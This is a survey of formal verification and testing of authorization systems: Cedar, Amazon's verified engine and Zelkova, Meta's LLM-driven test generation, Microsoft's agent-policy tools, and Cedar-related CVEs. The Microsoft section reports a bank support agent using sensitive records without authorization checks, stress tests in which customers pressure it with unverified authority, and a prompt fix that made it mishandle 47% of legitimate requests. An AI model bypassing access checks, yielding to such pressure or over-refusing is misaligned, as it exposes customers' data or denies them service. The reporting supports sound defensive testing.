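The team behind Cedar published a list of the bugs that each of its methods found, along with some that its tests missed. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the language's core. One is a readable, executable model, written in 1,673 lines of Lean. The team proved seven properties of this model, including that a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit" and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. The other is the production code, 15,693 lines of Rust, which has no such proofs.

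A program generates millions of inputs a day, each containing policies, data and a request, and checks that both versions give the same result. The team also directly tests properties of parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser, which reads the text of a policy. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

| Method | Bugs found | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
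| Proofs about the model | 4 | Validator, which checks policies against a schema |
| Comparing the model with the production code | 10 | Authorizer (6), validator (4) |
| Testing properties directly | 11 | Parser (6), validator (3), formatter (2) |

One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing missed it because those inputs were extremely unlikely to come up.

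The proofs concern only the model, so they couldn't find mistakes in the Rust code. The model could also be wrong in ways that the seven properties don't cover. For example, it rejected "::", which is a valid internet address. In another case, the model and the Rust code measured the length of a text differently, and neither was clearly wrong. The team eventually removed the feature because it was likely to confuse users.

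Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed inputs that the generators weren't designed to produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the nine was a mistake in the production code for `in`, the operator that policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. It could have caused the engine to decide a request wrongly even when the policy was correct.

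High coverage didn't prevent these gaps in the generated tests. One generator reached every line of the code it was testing, but many of its inputs only exercised error handling. In a typical run of another generator, 35.5% of the conditions were simply "true" or "false". The team added a generator that reduced that share to 9.7%.

### Replacing an authorization engine

Amazon authorizes requests to its cloud services with an engine that runs over a billion times a second. The company wanted to replace it with a faster, formally verified engine that would make the same decisions, but nobody had an exact statement of what the old engine did.

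In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe a four-year project to replace an authorization engine. They reconstructed a specification from the old engine's code and documentation, and proved 52 statements about it. They then wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the specification.

They then ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, gradually increasing the share from 0.1% to 100%, while the old engine still made the decisions. The new engine provably met its specification, but the comparison exposed unusual cases in which the specification didn't match the old engine. The team tried eight versions this way, and the last agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. Amazon deployed it in 2024.

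Even 10^15 agreements do not rule out disagreement. If the requests were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 3 in 10^15. At a billion requests a second, this would still allow one disagreement about every four days. Real requests also repeat each other, so the total overstates the evidence about unusual ones.

The old engine was the oracle in this comparison, which made sense because customers relied on its behavior. But the comparison could not detect a mistake that both engines shared. The airline could use the same method to replace an old cancellation rule, but a new rule would have no earlier decisions to compare against.

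### Zelkova

Amazon also checks the policies that customers write. Its solver-based analyser, Zelkova, determines, for example, whether a policy allows public access. Tools built on Zelkova summarise everything a policy permits or remove unwanted access from it.

Amazon uses this kind of analysis on a large scale. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, one of Zelkova's solvers, handles about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products. That figure doesn't measure how often the policies matched what customers wanted.

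The answers also depend on how Amazon translates ordinary words, such as "public", into logic. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (2024) that Zelkova treats a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. Someone had to choose that number, and a policy can fall below it and still admit an address its owner wanted to keep out.

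Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but a real decision can depend on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace in one company's account that requests to read a file in another account. The file owner's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole, and a policy in Ace's account lets Ace read the file. Together, these policies allow the request, but if Zelkova examines the owner's policy alone, it finds no permission for Ace. Requiring both policies to pass separately therefore gives the wrong answer.

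Barnett and colleagues describe a new tool that evaluates the owner's policy twice, once for Ace and once for Ace's account. To test this model, they generated about 1,500 cases covering different combinations of policy types and decisions, then compared the model with the real engine and a third program written from Amazon's public documentation.

The model and the engine agreed on every case. The third program differed on two unusual kinds of case that the documentation hadn't fully explained, and Amazon corrected the documentation. Such gaps can lead a customer who follows the documentation to write a policy that doesn't do what they intended. The tests assumed that Zelkova's analysis of each individual policy was right, so they weren't designed to find faults in that analysis.

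### Meta's privacy tests

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used to generate tests that protect its apps against privacy faults. ACH gives a language model a description of an earlier privacy fault, and the model creates mutants, which are copies of the code with similar faults added. ACH then checks whether each mutant behaves differently from the original, and a model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

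They ran it in late 2024 on code from products including Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp:

| Result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Classes (units of code) examined | 10,795 |
| Mutants that ran and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that a model judged to behave differently | 4,660 |
| New tests generated | 571 |
| Tests that engineers reviewed for usefulness | 191 |
| Tests that they accepted | 140 (73%) |

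Engineers also rated 175 of the tests for relevance to privacy, judging 9% definitely related and another 27% possibly related. Many of the accepted tests therefore had little to do with privacy, and the engineers accepted them because they reached new code or covered a tricky case. Nearly half of all 571 tests added no line coverage, although each detected a fault that the existing tests missed.

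Acceptance also depended on who was reviewing. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp engineers judged slightly more of them relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that the difference may be cultural. They don't report whether any of the tests later caught a real fault.

Meta (2025) goes further in a company post, saying that ACH "proves" its tests will catch bugs of the kind described. ACH shows only that each test catches a particular mutant. The tests can still miss a similar fault. The MC/DC tests, for example, caught the mutant with no confirmation check but missed the misread "or".

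### Tests that are meant to fail

Like most test generators, ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls these hardening tests because they protect the code against later changes. A catching test fails on a fault in the current change. Harman and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on hardening tests because the current behavior provides an easy oracle. A catching test requires someone or something to decide whether the new behavior is wrong.

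Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, report results from a system that generates catching tests when a programmer submits a change. The more effective of its two methods works as follows:

1. A model works out the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary.
2. It lists ways in which the change could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it makes a mutant of the old version that contains the possible fault.
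4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs the tests on the new version and keeps the ones that fail.

With this method, 6.4% of tests passed on the old version and failed on the new one, compared with 0.8% of the tests that ACH generated without seeing the change. Most of these failures were false alarms, because programmers usually change code to change what it does. Models and fixed rules therefore filter the failures before people review them, which reduced the reviewing work by about 70%. One of the fixed rules treats an unexpected change in access control as a sign of a real fault.

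The programmer then gets a short question instead of a test to debug. If someone accidentally changed the cancellation rule's limit from 24 to 48 hours, the question might be, "The rule used to deny a confirmed cancellation at 30 hours and now allows it. Is that expected?"

In autumn 2025, the team sent 41 such questions to engineers, who confirmed eight real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. The system targets high-risk changes, so the share of serious faults may be lower elsewhere. Engineers needed a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so Becker and colleagues consider one real fault in five reports acceptable. Meta (2026) presents catching tests as a way to keep up with AI agents, which have made software development much faster.

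Becker and colleagues examined 22,126 tests, including those from methods used for comparison, but didn't estimate how many faults the system missed. The filters identified false alarms with over 98% precision. As the researchers point out, almost all the failures were false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything could have scored about as well. They believe their filters discarded no real faults, but they didn't measure this.

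The deployed system also uses the old version's behavior as its baseline. It could flag a change from 24 to 48, but not a first version that already used 48. Harman and colleagues expect that catching tests could eventually find faults in new features and existing code, which is closer to what checking a newly generated rule requires.

### When the rule is right but the system fails

Microsoft's tutorial *Chapter 6* shows how separately tested policies can fail when combined. A policy for an AI agent passes all eight tests, although two of them repeat earlier requests. The tutorial then combines policies for two roles with a policy for two environments, and checks five tools in every combination. One of the 20 decisions is wrong because it lets the "reader" role write files. A rule that allows everything in the development environment has a higher priority than the role's restriction.

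The tutorial also shows a fault that a test checking only for "allow" or "deny" would miss. Someone edits the message attached to a money-transfer rule and removes the words "requires human approval". The rule still returns "deny", but other software checks the message for those words. Without them, it blocks the transfer permanently instead of requesting a person's approval.

Microsoft has also released two open-source tools for AI agents. ASSERT turns a written requirement into test conversations and runs them on the agent, and the Agent Control Specification (ACS) enforces rules while the agent works. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates them on a bank's support agent that must verify authorization before it uses sensitive customers' records.

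The agent had a correct, tested rule for deposit accounts. But the developers later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records, and those services never called the rule.

The agent violated the requirement on 8% of 72 generated prompts. A stronger prompt reduced this to 6%, and a shared Rego rule that used each record's risk level reduced it to zero. Even with zero violations in 72 prompts, the true rate could still be about 4% if the prompts were a random sample of real use. Microsoft says the cases are synthetic and don't show how often such failures happen in production.

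If a service supplies no risk level, the published Rego rule treats the record as "standard" and doesn't block it. A developer who adds a service and forgets that field would again leave sensitive records unprotected.

Some requirements don't depend on a field that code can check. In a second demonstration, customers pressured the agent by claiming authority that nobody had verified. A stronger prompt and a model-based classifier each reduced violations to zero on 120 new cases. The prompt made the agent mishandle 47% of legitimate requests, while the classifier left that rate at 27%, the same as the original agent's.

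Similar gaps have appeared in released software that uses Cedar. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a high-severity flaw in a package that connects Cedar to Express, a framework for web applications. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cedar-Policy/Authorization-for-Expressjs package* (2026) explains that the package used the full web address, including the query string (the part after the question mark), to decide which action to check, while Express ignored the query string when it chose what to run. A user could therefore alter the query string so that Cedar answered correctly about one action while the application performed another.

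OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes another high-severity flaw, in the package for using Cedar from Java. When the package converted a value into Cedar code, it failed to mark special characters as ordinary text. In some circumstances, an attacker could therefore supply a value that became part of the policy, and Cedar would apply a rule that the policy's owner never wrote.
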